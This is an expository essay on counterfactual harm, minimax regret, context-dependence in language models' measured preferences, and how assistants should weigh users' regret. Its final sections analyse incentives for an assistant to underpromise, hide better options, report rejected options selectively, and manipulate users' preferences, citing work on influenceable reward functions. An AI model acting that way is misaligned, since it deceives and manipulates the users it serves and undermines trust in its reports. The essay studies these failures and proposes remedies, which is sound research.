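Richens and colleagues prove that systems whose objectives leave out counterfactuals will choose needlessly harmful policies after some changes in their environment. They also tested their method on choosing drug doses, using a model fitted to data from a randomised trial. Its doses were significantly less harmful than the standard method's and no less effective.

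The main objection is that avoiding harm can lead to more deaths. In the example with w = 1, the system would still reject Treatment 2 if it cured 86% of patients and killed 14%, even though Treatment 2 would then save six more people in every hundred than Treatment 1. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) discusses a sharper version of this objection from Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil.

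In that version, a player of Russian roulette chooses between a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. She earns credit only if she survives and the other gun would have killed her. The credit is 1 if she chose the more dangerous gun and ½ if she chose the safer one. If the two outcomes are independent, choosing the more dangerous gun earns 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 on average, and choosing the safer gun earns ½ × 6/7 × 1/6 = 3/42, so the rule favors the more dangerous gun.

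Koch and colleagues reply that the weights are unreasonable for roulette but could be reasonable elsewhere. Suppose a judge can release a defendant or impose cash bail, and the defendant's chance of avoiding rearrest is 5/6 if released and 6/7 with bail. On the same independence assumption, bail prevents rearrest for about 14% of defendants but causes it for about 12%. A judge who thinks it is worse for the state to cause harm than to fail to prevent it may prefer release.

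Koch and colleagues also respond to the objection that such preferences violate the axioms of expected utility. They prove that the preferences satisfy the axioms if each outcome includes what every option would have produced. This is a form of redescription and has a similar drawback, because people must rank policies that nobody could carry out, such as treating exactly those patients who would die without treatment and recover with it.

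A more practical difficulty is that nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient under both treatments. A trial shows how many people survive on each treatment, but not how many survive on one and would have died on the other. In the roulette case, the rule picks the more dangerous gun only if more than 1 in 42 players would survive it but die from the safer one. The death rates alone are compatible with any share from zero to 6 in 42.

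Koch and colleagues identify a class of objectives that avoids this problem by adding together separate terms for each possible outcome. Trials can provide all the information needed to evaluate these objectives. The harm measure above is not in this class because it depends on the two outcomes jointly, so using it requires assumptions about how the outcomes are related.

Measuring harm against a default action can also give the wrong answer. Suppose a robot gives a patient a fatal dose moments before a nurse would have done the same. The patient is no worse off than if the robot had done nothing, so the measured harm is zero. In 2022, Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern responded to such cases with a definition of harm based on what actually caused the outcome. Its reference point is a fixed default level of utility instead of a default action.

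### Minimax regret

Minimax regret, which Savage proposed in 1951, is a rule for choosing without probabilities. An option's regret in each state, or way the world may turn out, is its shortfall from the best outcome available in that state, as in John Quiggin's version of regret theory. The rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. For an AI system that doesn't know what people want, each state can be a different candidate for the true reward function.

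| | State 1 | State 2 | Largest regret with A and B | Largest regret with A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 10 | – | 10 |

With only A and B available, A falls 3 short of the best payoff in state 2 and B falls 4 short in state 1, so the rule picks A. Adding C raises the best payoff in state 2 from 6 to 10. A then falls 7 short in state 2, while B falls 4 short in each state, so the rule picks B. Adding C therefore reverses the choice between A and B, even though the rule doesn't pick C.

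Herman Chernoff objected to this menu dependence in 1954. Two other rules avoid it. The rule that maximises the average payoff with equal odds picks A from both menus, and the rule that picks the option with the best worst case picks B from both. Unlike the guest in Sen's tea example, the system gets no new information from the larger menu, because it already has all the payoffs. As with Quiggin's version, whoever controls the menu has some control over the choice. For example, an engineer who lets a robot consider one more plan can change which of the original plans it carries out.

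In 2009, Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier used minimax regret to plan with an incompletely specified reward function. They also used regret to choose the next question for the user. In their experiments, the method found near-optimal policies without a full specification of the reward. Minimax regret suits this purpose because it is less pessimistic than planning for the worst case. If every policy scores badly under one candidate reward, all of them have low regret under it, so that candidate has little effect on the choice.

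Later work applies the rule to uncertainty about the environment. In 2020 Michael Dennis and colleagues trained an agent in mazes designed by a second system, which looked for mazes where the agent's regret was high. The researchers didn't know the best possible score in each maze, so they estimated regret by comparing the agent with another agent trained alongside it. The method produced gradually harder mazes, and agents trained this way did better in unfamiliar ones. But the estimate can miss the first agent's mistakes if the agent it is compared with is weak.

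Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues applied the idea in 2025 to systems that learn the wrong goal because it leads to the same behaviour as the right one during training. They prove that this can happen when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises worst-case expected regret. In grid worlds, regret-based methods were more robust than training on randomly chosen environments, although they did not always find the policy with the lowest worst-case expected regret.

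Focusing on the worst case can also stop a system from improving. Suppose that in one environment an agent has to choose between two identical doors without knowing which leads to the reward, so no policy can eliminate its regret. Once its regret in every other environment is below that level, doing better in those environments doesn't lower its maximum regret, which is all that the minimax objective measures. Michael Beukman and colleagues described this problem in 2024 and proposed a refinement that keeps the minimax guarantee while continuing to improve the agent's performance in the other environments.

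## Whether language models' own choices depend on context

Developers choose a language model's training objective, but the trained model's choices may still depend on wording, reference points and the other options offered in ways nobody intended. This matters when people let a model invest their money or shop for them, and when safety researchers try to work out which trade-offs a model would make. In this research, "preferences" means patterns in a model's choices and does not imply that the model feels or wants anything.

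### From forced choices to a utility scale

The usual method shows a model two outcomes, makes it pick one, and repeats this for many pairs. Researchers then fit a Thurstonian model, a relative of the Bradley–Terry model in which each outcome has an average utility μ and a noise level σ:

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both noise levels are 0.5, a gap of 0.5 between the average utilities gives A a 76% chance of being picked.

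Researchers ask each question with the options in both orders, because models often favour an option for its place in the list. If a model picks A 90% of the time when A comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second, the average is 70%. A model that always picks the first option averages 50% for every pair, so it looks indifferent. Researchers also paraphrase the questions, repeat them, and vary the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are.

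If a model's choices depended on the menu, adding option C would change its odds of choosing A over B, averaged over the possible orders of the options. Detecting this requires data on menus of three or more options. If its choices depended on a reference point, the model would choose differently between the same final outcomes when they are described as gains than when they are described as losses. Position bias depends only on where an option appears in the list, so it is distinct from both effects.

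### Adding a third option

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, separated models' preference for an option's content from their bias towards its position. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios with different expected returns and risks by answering with a single letter. They then swapped the letters and compared the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two letters' probabilities. If the log-odds favour A by 3 when it labels portfolio X and by 1 when it labels portfolio Y, then half the difference, 1, is the preference for X over Y, and the average, 2, is the bias towards A.

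When both letters labelled the same portfolio, nine of the twelve models gave one letter more than 95% of the probability on average. This bias has little effect when one portfolio is clearly better. After correction for position, every model favoured portfolios with a higher return and lower risk, and preference cycles were rare.

All twelve models were risk averse, but to different degrees. According to the fitted utilities, Claude 4.6 Sonnet would prefer a portfolio with a 12% return and a 30% standard deviation to one with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation, while Ministral 3 would prefer the safer portfolio.

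The models did worst on Luce's independence of irrelevant alternatives. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than the other two changed the odds between those two. On an index where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for the smaller Llama 3.1 model. But the index also depends on how strongly a model's log-odds respond to utility, and Gemma's respond about 38 times as strongly as Llama's. The same disturbance, worth one percentage point of return, would give Gemma a score of 0.37 and Llama 0.98. The scores therefore show that the models' choices depend on the menu, but they are a poor way to rank the models.

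In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested how Jev, a commercial model that assigns a probability to each option on a list, sorts texts into categories. They ran every list twice to measure the random variation between identical runs and subtract it. Each kind of added option still changed the odds between the right answer and its strongest rival, typically by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7.

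An added option similar to the rival took probability mainly from the rival, as "feline" should take choices from "cat" rather than "dog". A decoy effect would have made the rival more popular. This is only a rough test of decoys, because the added categories were not inferior versions of the rival, and sorting texts has right answers, unlike choosing by preference. Buchanan and Foster's third portfolio was not a decoy either, since it was worse than both of the others. Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option removed nearly all of the menu dependence, but Jev then picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often.

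Position bias can also change direction between tasks, so researchers have to measure it separately in each setting. Most of the open-weight models that Buchanan and Foster tested favoured the first option. But in shopping experiments with three products, *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports that listing a product first lowered its chance of selection by 16 to 37 percentage points across six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

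### The same question in a news article or a vlog

People usually give a model a task, such as writing an article, rather than a bare question. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the task changes the model's choices. The researchers asked five models the same pairwise questions in a neutral prompt and in four writing tasks: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a vlog script. The models could reason briefly before choosing, and made more than 1.2 million decisions in total.

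In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. Each of 300 tests compared one model's answers on one trait between two contexts, and 37% showed a statistically significant difference. For the larger Llama model, changing the context produced significant differences in 37% of tests, paraphrasing in 10%, and changing the temperature in 5%. All five models ranked richer countries relatively higher in the neutral prompt and lower in the vlog. A researcher who used only the neutral prompt would therefore overestimate the bias toward richer countries in other settings.

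The second experiment fitted utilities to 50 outcomes, including deaths averted, sums of money and changes to AI systems. The overall rankings were similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Rankings within a category, such as lives saved in different regions, were less stable than the overall ranking.

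Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates, the ratios of two outcomes' utilities when "no change" counts as zero. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. Comparing the extremes exaggerates the difference between contexts, because random errors push the extremes apart. On average, two contexts differed by a factor of 1.55. Context also changed the order of some outcomes that matter for safety. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the vlog and for none in the other three contexts.

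### Shopping cues and stated principles

Context can also carry information about the user. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) asked twelve models to choose between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. Some prompts framed the purchase as a pleasure, such as a treat after a small reward, and others as a practical necessity.

Every model chose the expensive product more often when the purchase was for pleasure, on average more than twice as often. People's choices shift in the same direction. The theory that Sun and colleagues tested also predicts that people thinking about pleasure care more about quality and less about price. In the ten models where the researchers could measure this, only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes, and 12% showed the reverse of both. The models' choices therefore seem to shift for different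 reasons than people's do. Sun and colleagues did not give people the same questions, so the human side of the comparison comes from theory and earlier studies.

A larger model was not reliably less sensitive to context, and letting models reason first did not reduce the effect. This sensitivity is not necessarily a failure. Someone who mentions that a purchase is a treat may want the better product, and a shopping assistant that ignored the remark would serve her badly.

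In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared the principles that models state with the choices they make. They asked a general question in ten wordings, then set specific problems that tested the same principle. The share of answers that followed a principle differed between the general and specific questions by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

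Some of these differences are not contradictions. One general question asks whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, while the specific problem tells the model it is Peter and asks whom he likes. A model could describe people accurately and still give Peter different tastes. Another general question asks whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, while one of the specific problems involves sacrificing two. The study shows that a stated principle is a poor guide to choices in specific cases, but not that the model holds two incompatible preferences.

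### Framing, loss aversion and anticipated regret

Describing the same outcomes as gains or losses is a cleaner test, because the wording adds no information. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) used problems such as an outbreak that threatens 600 people. The safe option is described as either saving 200 of them for certain or letting 400 die for certain. The risky option has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. The researchers wrote every scenario in both versions and randomised the order of the options.

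When the wording emphasised losses, all six models chose the safe option less often, by 27 to 79 percentage points. GPT-4.1, for example, chose it every time in the gain version and 38% of the time in the loss version. When GPT-4.1 could first read four cards of extra information, the difference fell to 4 points. For GPT-4o-mini, the difference rose from 60 points to 66. Most of the cards listed drawbacks of the risky option, so they could have made the safe option more popular without making the model less sensitive to wording.

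None of these models reasoned before answering. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a 2026 comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues, which found that conversational models were sensitive to framing and reasoning models were not. This is compatible with the shopping results, because a model that reasons can recognize that two descriptions are equivalent and still have no grounds for ignoring a hint about what the user wants.

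Evidence of loss aversion is much weaker. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, had nine models choose between sure sums and even-chance gambles over gains and losses of £0.20 to £12, and estimated λ at between 0.88 and 1.59. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) likewise found λ to be about 1 in Qwen3 models that reason before answering. Marks and Vollberg contrast their figures with human estimates of around 2, but experiments with balanced lists found little loss aversion in people when the sums were this small. The models may therefore differ less from people than the comparison suggests.

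Marks and Vollberg also asked the models how good or bad each outcome would feel. When models rated one outcome at a time, most rated gains as more intense than equal losses. When two of the models rated all the outcomes in a single prompt, their ratings became almost proportional to the money, and the stronger response to gains disappeared or reversed. Human annotators can also give different ratings depending on how they are asked.

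The models' own ratings did not reliably predict their choices better than the amounts of money did. This is the closest available test of anticipated regret, but the models rated amounts won or lost, not what a rejected option would have paid. *The Compositional Architecture of Regret in Large Language Models* (2025) counts a model as showing regret when it admits an earlier mistake, so it does not test anticipated regret. Researchers could test it directly by telling a model whether it will learn the result of the gamble it rejects, as experiments on feedback have done with people. They could also change which payments occur in the same state while keeping each gamble's odds and the display layout fixed.

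### Are the utilities coherent?

These results seem to conflict with *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which argues that value systems have already emerged in language models. According to Trhlik and colleagues, the study collected pairwise choices over 500 outcomes from 23 models and fitted a Thurstonian utility model to each model's choices. The fit improved with model size, and the choices were robust to changes in language, phrasing and option labels, and to unrelated text before the question.

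A good fit to a single utility scale is evidence that a model's choices have structure, because random choices, or choices full of cycles, would not fit one. Buchanan and Foster's finding that cycles are rare is further evidence of this. But Mazeika and colleagues' questions offered two outcomes at a time, so the data cannot show whether adding a third would change the odds of choosing one over the other. Putting unrelated text before a question also does not test whether the model's choices change when it is writing a school essay.

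Trhlik and colleagues' method can show that a model's utility scale changes between tasks, but its choices may still be coherent within each task. For example, a model could have one coherent set of utilities for news articles and another for vlogs. The correlation of 0.96 also supports Mazeika and colleagues' claim about broad priorities, such as ranking saving a life above receiving money. The evidence counts mainly against treating exchange rates and the order of closely ranked outcomes as fixed properties of a model.

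Mazeika and colleagues' result is compatible with the view that models merely reflect their training data, because a model that imitates consistent patterns in human writing will also make consistent choices. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) nevertheless presents the result as a challenge to that view.

### Imitation, training or measurement

Imitation explains some of the results well. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 about two currencies of equal value, adding that people preferred 12 units of one to 11 of the other. Both models then favoured the first currency, although this preference is no evidence that people like it better, since 12 units are worth more than 11. In another experiment, the models read scientific papers that described loss aversion as a bias. The more loss aversion a paper reported, the more the models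 showed. The prompt told them to use only the information provided, which may have encouraged copying. These experiments show that models can copy a bias from text in the prompt, but not that they learned their usual biases from training data.

Simple imitation of people does not explain why models rated gains as more intense than losses, or why shopping cues rarely changed how much weight models gave to price and quality, though they do change it in people. Preference training might explain some of these differences. *CogBias* (2026) notes earlier findings that models trained to follow instructions were sometimes more sensitive to gain and loss wording. Sun and colleagues suggest that models infer what a user wants from context, which training on human approval could encourage. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned a Llama model to have a chosen level of risk aversion, which shows that later training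 can change such preferences.

But Marks and Vollberg found the stronger response to gains in a base model, which had received no such training. They call this result preliminary. Trhlik and colleagues attribute context effects to the initial training on text, because the effects appear in models from different developers and with different architectures. That argument is weak, since those developers also train their models to be helpful in similar ways. A better test would compare the same model's answers to the same questions before and after preference training.

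Measurement problems explain part of the evidence, including the models' apparent preferences between identical portfolios and probably some of the change in feeling ratings. They are a less plausible explanation for the framing effects, which were large and appeared even when order was randomised, or for the effects of writing tasks, which were much larger than those of paraphrasing. But a model's choices can change without its own preferences changing. A model writing a Reddit post may choose what it predicts a Reddit user would say, and Trhlik and colleagues did not try to distinguish this from a change in the model's own preferences.

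### What a claim about a model's preferences should include

Someone deciding whether to deploy a model may care less about the cause than about whether the measured preferences predict the model's choices in use. A safety test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that used only the neutral prompt would have missed the cases in which the model ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death. An investor who measured a model's risk aversion by having it choose between two portfolios at a time would not know how it chooses from a list of fifty portfolios.

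Researchers who claim that a model prefers A to B should report the task, the wording, the other options on the list, whether the model reasoned before answering, and how they corrected for the order of the options. Developers can then repeat the measurement with the tasks and sets of options that the model will face in use. They should not aim to remove every effect of context, because some context gives the model information about what its user wants. A choice that changes when the same outcomes are described differently is harder to defend, since the user's interests are the same under both descriptions.

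## What an assistant should do about a user's regret and disappointment

An AI assistant that shops, books or invests for a user has to decide how to treat her feelings about the results. The Kőszegi–Rabin user from earlier can have a sure £3 or a coin toss for £10. Suppose her assistant commits her to one of them well in advance. If losses relative to her expectations count as part of her welfare, the toss is worth 2.5 to her, and the assistant should take the £3. If those losses are a mistake to correct for, the toss is worth its average of 5, and the assistant should take the toss. More data about her choices would not settle this, because both views are consistent with the same description of how she chooses.

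### Whether a felt loss counts

One reason to count regret and disappointment is that they are real experiences. A hotel guest who pays extra for a quiet room does not have to prove that noise harms her, and the same seems true of someone who pays to avoid a likely disappointment. An assistant that ignored these feelings would put its user through avoidable disappointment for a slightly better average outcome.

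The case for correcting a user's regret and disappointment is that they distort choices whose effects last much longer than the feelings do. The homeowners who overpaid for a lower deductible avoided the thought of a painful bill, but lost about $75 a year on average. A person may also refuse a bet, then accept it when someone describes the same final amounts as gains. It is hard to see how the description could change which choice is better for her.

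Reck and Seibold (2023), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, express the disagreement as a switch:

welfare = ordinary utility + π × gain–loss utility.

Setting π to 1 counts gains and losses relative to the reference point as part of a person's good, while setting it to 0 treats them as a bias. In the simplest model, where only falling short of the reference point matters, lowering that point never makes the person worse off under either setting. If π is 1, she feels a smaller loss. If π is 0, the feeling doesn't count, but she gives up less of other things to avoid it.

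Reck and Seibold apply this to German pensions. Workers in their data were about 30 times as likely to retire in the month they reached the official retirement age, 65, as a smooth pattern would predict. In the model, workers compare their years of leisure with the years they would have if they retired at the official age, so raising that age lowers their reference point. In simulations, raising it to 66 increased total welfare, including the effect on public finances, by about €7,600 per worker if π is 0 and €8,700 if π is 1. Raising the pension bonus for each year of delayed retirement from 6% to 10.4% instead increased welfare by about €8,200 per worker if π is 0 but reduced it by about €500 if π is 1.

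Researchers can observe that retirements cluster at 65, but the welfare figures depend on the model. Taken literally, the simplest model implies that governments should set the retirement age as high as possible. Reck and Seibold resist this conclusion, partly because people might not believe an extreme official age. People may also compare their consumption with a reference point, which rises with a later retirement age. Allowing for this reduced the gain from a retirement age of 66 to about €2,700 if π is 1. In the abstract of the published version (2026), Reck and Seibold claim benefits for "local increases" in the age.

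The result also changes when an assistant makes the choice. If π is 0, lower expectations help a worker only by improving her own decisions, so they don't help a user whose assistant has already decided for her.

In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge welfare from choices alone. One option is unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, however the choice is presented. An analyst may discard choices that rest on a clear misunderstanding. Someone who keeps £200 under one description and takes the equivalent gamble under another has no unambiguous preference, unless the analyst has reason to discard one of the choices. An assistant that follows this approach avoids imposing a verdict, but it gets no guidance in the cases where reference points matter most.

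Robert Sugden, who helped to develop regret theory, would have the assistant stop looking for the user's true preferences. In *The Community of Advantage*, Sugden (2018) accepts that people's choices vary with features of the context that seem irrelevant to their welfare. But he denies that people have an "inner rational agent" whose orderly preferences are hidden by errors, and in a 2021 reply to critics he defends his claim that the idea of such an agent has no basis in psychology. He holds that it is in each person's interest to have more opportunity, even if their choices are inconsistent. An assistant that followed this view would offer a wide range of options and carry out whatever the user picked.

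Dold, van Emmerick and Fabian (2025), in *Taking psychology seriously*, call this a step in the right direction but insufficient. In practice, an assistant cannot usefully show someone four thousand hotels, so it has to decide which to leave out and which to put first, and a rule in favour of opportunity does not settle either question. Each extra hotel also gives a user who dreads regret another option to regret passing up.

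### Promising less

Counting felt losses creates another problem when the assistant influences what the user expects. Suppose a developer scores an assistant by the value of the outcome, plus any gain over what the assistant promised, or minus twice any shortfall.

| | Promises 6 | Promises 10 | Promises 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers 9 | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| Delivers 10 | 14 | 10 | 6 |

If a plan's score is the value of its outcome, plus any amount by which the outcome exceeds what was promised, minus twice any shortfall, then promising 12 and delivering 10 scores 10 − 2 × 2 = 6, while promising 6 and delivering 9 scores 9 + 3 = 12. An assistant that chose between these two plans by score would make the lower promise and deliver the worse outcome.

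For any fixed promise, the better outcome scores higher, so the assistant has a reason to deliver 9 instead of 10 only if the worse outcome comes with a lower promise. This can easily happen when one option takes more persuasion than another. To get the user's approval for an expensive hotel worth 10, the assistant may have to tell her how good it is, which gives a score of 10. A cheaper hotel worth 9 needs no persuasion, so the assistant can describe it as a 6 and score 12. When the outcome exceeds the promise, an extra unit of outcome adds 2 to the score and a unit off the promise adds 1. The assistant therefore gains by giving up a unit of outcome whenever this lets it lower the promise by more than two units.

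Low promises also cause harm that the score doesn't measure. People use forecasts to make decisions, so someone told that a trip will be worth 6 may stay home when it would have been worth 10.

Underpromising works less well on experienced users. A user who learns that "6" usually means 9 will expect 9, and the score falls to 9, below the 10 for an honest promise that the assistant keeps. New users and people making one-off purchases are less protected because they have had little chance to learn this.

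The arithmetic is certain, but whether people's satisfaction follows this score is an empirical question, and some evidence suggests it doesn't. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) cites an experiment by Denisova and Cairns in which players enjoyed a game more when they expected its AI to adapt to them, even though it didn't adapt. If high expectations make people happier with the same result, an assistant trained on satisfaction will learn to overpromise. Expectations are also easy to raise. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) found that people expected more of a tool when it was simply labelled as AI-assisted.

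An assistant can also change the standard by which people judge others. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who used a flattering assistant became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. How close the AI came to the people in their lives in making them feel understood accounted statistically for 41% of the effect. How understood the AI made them feel did not explain the effect by itself. The assistant seems to have raised their reference point, though this kind of statistical analysis cannot prove the cause.

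### Hiding what might have been

An assistant scored on the user's regret has a reason to control what she learns after the choice as well as before it. Suppose the score is the value of her outcome minus its shortfall from the best alternative she knows about. If she picks a hotel worth 10 from a full list and later learns that another would have been worth 14, the score is 10 − 4 = 6. If she never learns this, the score is 10. If the assistant shows her only one hotel, worth 9, and she never hears of the others, the score is 9. Hiding the result and shortening the list both score higher than showing her everything, and shortening the list also leaves her with a worse hotel.

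If the score also rewards the user's pleasure at having chosen well, the assistant scores highest by reporting only the rejected hotels that turned out badly. The user would then have no way to notice that the assistant was serving her poorly.

This incentive depends on treating regret purely as a feeling. Some people care about what they could have had even if they never learn about it, just as the doctor with one kidney to give cares that each patient had a chance. Hiding a better option from these people doesn't remove their loss. A developer could reflect this in the score by measuring the shortfall from the best hotel that existed, whether or not the assistant showed it. The assistant could then reduce regret only by finding better hotels.

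There is a little evidence that users give lower satisfaction ratings when an assistant is candid. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) compared users' satisfaction with genuine answers, made-up answers and refusals. People were considerably happier with a refusal when it was explained, but those who saw a few explained refusals still gave an average rating of 3.21 across all responses, compared with 3.38 for those who saw none. The difference only just reached statistical significance, and the study concerned missing answers rather than missed options. Still, training on such ratings would slightly reward an assistant for never admitting that it could not answer.

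### Choosing when the result will come out

People's choices also depend on whether they expect to learn what the rejected option would have given them. Suppose someone can take £45 or toss a coin for an even chance of £100, and she values each outcome at the money she gets, minus half of any extra the other option would have given her. If she tosses, she has an even chance of winning nothing and regretting the £45, so the toss is worth 50 − ½ × ½ × 45 = 38.75. If she takes the £45 and the coin is never tossed, she has nothing to regret, and the £45 is worth 45. If she takes it knowing she will see the coin land, she has an even chance of learning that she missed £55 more, so it is worth 45 − ½ × ½ × 55 = 31.25. She therefore tosses the coin only if she would see the result either way.

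*Consequences of Regret Aversion* (Zeelenberg, Beattie and colleagues, 1996) found that anticipated regret can lead people to take risks as well as avoid them, whereas earlier experiments had suggested that it simply makes people cautious. The 1996 experiments varied which of two gambles' results people would see regardless of their choice. People could avoid regret by choosing the gamble whose result they would see anyway, and they tended to do so even when it was the riskier one. *Consequences of Regret Aversion-2* (Zeelenberg and Beattie, 1997) reported further experiments on both anticipated and experienced regret.

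Most of this research used hypothetical choices by students. *Consequences of regret aversion in real life* (Zeelenberg and Pieters, 2004) compared two Dutch lotteries instead. State Lottery tickets have printed numbers, so someone who doesn't buy one never learns whether she would have won. In the Postcode Lottery, the number is the player's own postcode, so a household that doesn't play can find out that its street has won. Four studies with people who were not students extended the earlier findings on regret to these real decisions, although the two lotteries also differ in other ways.

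*Feedback-induced dispositional changes in risk preferences* reports seven experiments with 538 people in which feedback consistently increased risk-taking. Regret aversion predicts this when the alternative to the gamble is a known sum, as in the coin example. However, people who see repeated results may also revise their view of the odds, which could also explain the increase.

An assistant therefore has no neutral policy on feedback. Promising to report how the rejected investments did will push some users towards risk, and promising not to report it will push them away from risk.

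### Changing the user instead of the outcome

Promising less raises the score by lowering the standard the user applies. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the general problem with a model in which a person's reward function depends on her state of mind, and the AI's actions can change that state.

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first exposure, which scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure scores +100. If the system maximises the sum of his reactions at the time, influencing him gives a positive total by the third step, even though the original Bob would never have wanted it.

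Carroll and colleagues prove that in a broad class of problems with two possible reward functions, a system that plans far enough ahead will influence the person if her average reward afterwards is higher than any it could achieve without influencing her. Planning over a shorter period doesn't solve the problem, because the system then has no reason to avoid harms that come later. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks immediately but reduces trust over time. Underpromising may be similar, because the harm comes when the user stops believing the forecasts.

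They then compare eight objectives, such as scoring everything by the person's original or final reward function. Each can either reward unwanted influence or make the system so cautious that it often does nothing. They liken ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback to using the final function, because annotators judge an answer after reading it, when any flattery in it has already influenced them. Their small, invented examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often real systems fail in these ways.

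*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that an objective defined only by satisfying people's expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects those preferences from one that shapes them. The hotel example supports this, because a user who expected 6 and got 9 is pleased and gives the same rating whether the forecast was an honest mistake or a tactic.

### Whether preferences are the right target

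*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) treats such problems as a reason to stop making preferences the target of alignment. It argues that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and that preferences change with context, so an instruction to satisfy them does not specify which ones. It proposes that a general assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant. Such an assistant would admit uncertainty about what the user wants, help her decide when options are hard to compare, and let her values develop without manipulating them.

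On their account, much existing training already works this way. An annotator who judges how well an answer follows instructions is applying a standard for answers rather than reporting what would be best for her own life.

They also describe an incentive very close to underpromising. If a system earns reward for following whatever instructions it currently has, and adds up this reward over time, it has a reason to talk the user into giving it easier instructions. As a remedy, they suggest a system that ranks outcomes only within a fixed sequence of instructions and has no preference between sequences.

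If we treat each promise in the table as fixed in the same way, the assistant prefers delivering 10 to delivering 9 in every column but has no preference between columns, so it has no reason to promise less. But it still has to tell the user something about the hotel, and this objective gives it no reason to tell the truth, so honesty has to come from a separate rule. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept that nobody yet knows how to build such incomplete preferences into large systems.

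Several papers from 2026 develop this criticism. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* points out that a deployed model keeps optimising for a snapshot of its users' preferences while the users change. *Positive Alignment* holds that a role's standards may sometimes override preferences. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* proposes aligning AI with standards that people endorse on reflection, such as being "accurate rather than flattering". That standard would forbid both a false promise and a selective report.

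A defender of preferences as the target can reply that developers need some source for the standards. If they ask people what a good assistant would do, the answers may depend on framing and mood as much as any other judgement. Overriding a user because the assistant's role calls for it is also the kind of paternalism that Sugden opposes. The two sides disagree less about small tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that learning a reward from preferences is reasonable for buying groceries or planning a trip, where people know what trade-offs they want. They object to using it for an assistant that accompanies someone for years.

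### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to fix the reference point at a level the assistant cannot influence, such as an independent forecast or what the user expected before the conversation began. If that level is 10, delivering 10 scores 10 and delivering 9 scores 7, whatever the assistant says. But the fixed level can go out of date. If a strike cancels half the day's flights, a sensible traveller lowers her expectations, but the reference point stays at what she would expect on a normal day.

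Whoever sets the reference level also determines how much risk the assistant takes for the user. Suppose the choice is between a sure 10 and an even chance of 15 or 6. With a reference level of 10, the sure option scores 10 and the gamble scores ½ × 20 + ½ × (−2) = 9, so the assistant takes the sure option. With a reference level of 6, the sure option scores 14 and the gamble scores ½ × 24 + ½ × 6 = 15, so the assistant takes the gamble.

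Carroll and colleagues suggest avoiding the choice by letting the assistant act only if the result is at least as good as inaction under every reward function the person might come to have. Suppose the user already has the sure 10 and might come to expect either 6 or 10. The gamble is better than the sure 10 under one of these expectations and worse under the other, so the assistant must leave her with the sure 10. This rule protects her from influence but, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, often makes the assistant useless.

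Scoring only outcomes removes the assistant's reward for lowering expectations or hiding results, but it also amounts to setting π to 0. The assistant would then take the gamble above because its average is 10.5, even for a user who would be miserable with 6. It would also see no value in warning her that a parcel will be late, unless the warning changed what she did.

A disclosure rule would require honest forecasts and a report on the rejected options. It would make manipulation easier to detect, but it would also cause some of the regret the assistant was meant to prevent, and the coin example suggests that it would change some users' choices. A developer could reduce these effects by having an auditor compare the forecasts and rejected options with what happened, and by showing users their missed chances only if they ask. The auditor would need access to options the assistant never displayed,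 because what the user saw doesn't reveal whether any were left out.

The last remedy is to ask the user for her considered view. Before a trip, the assistant could explain that one booking is better on average and another is less likely to disappoint, and ask which matters more to her. It could also ask whether she wants to know how the other hotels turned out. This lets her set π herself, which respects Sugden's objection to experts setting it for her. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) says that reinforcement learning from human feedback treats passing reactions and settled commitments alike, and asking the user separates them.

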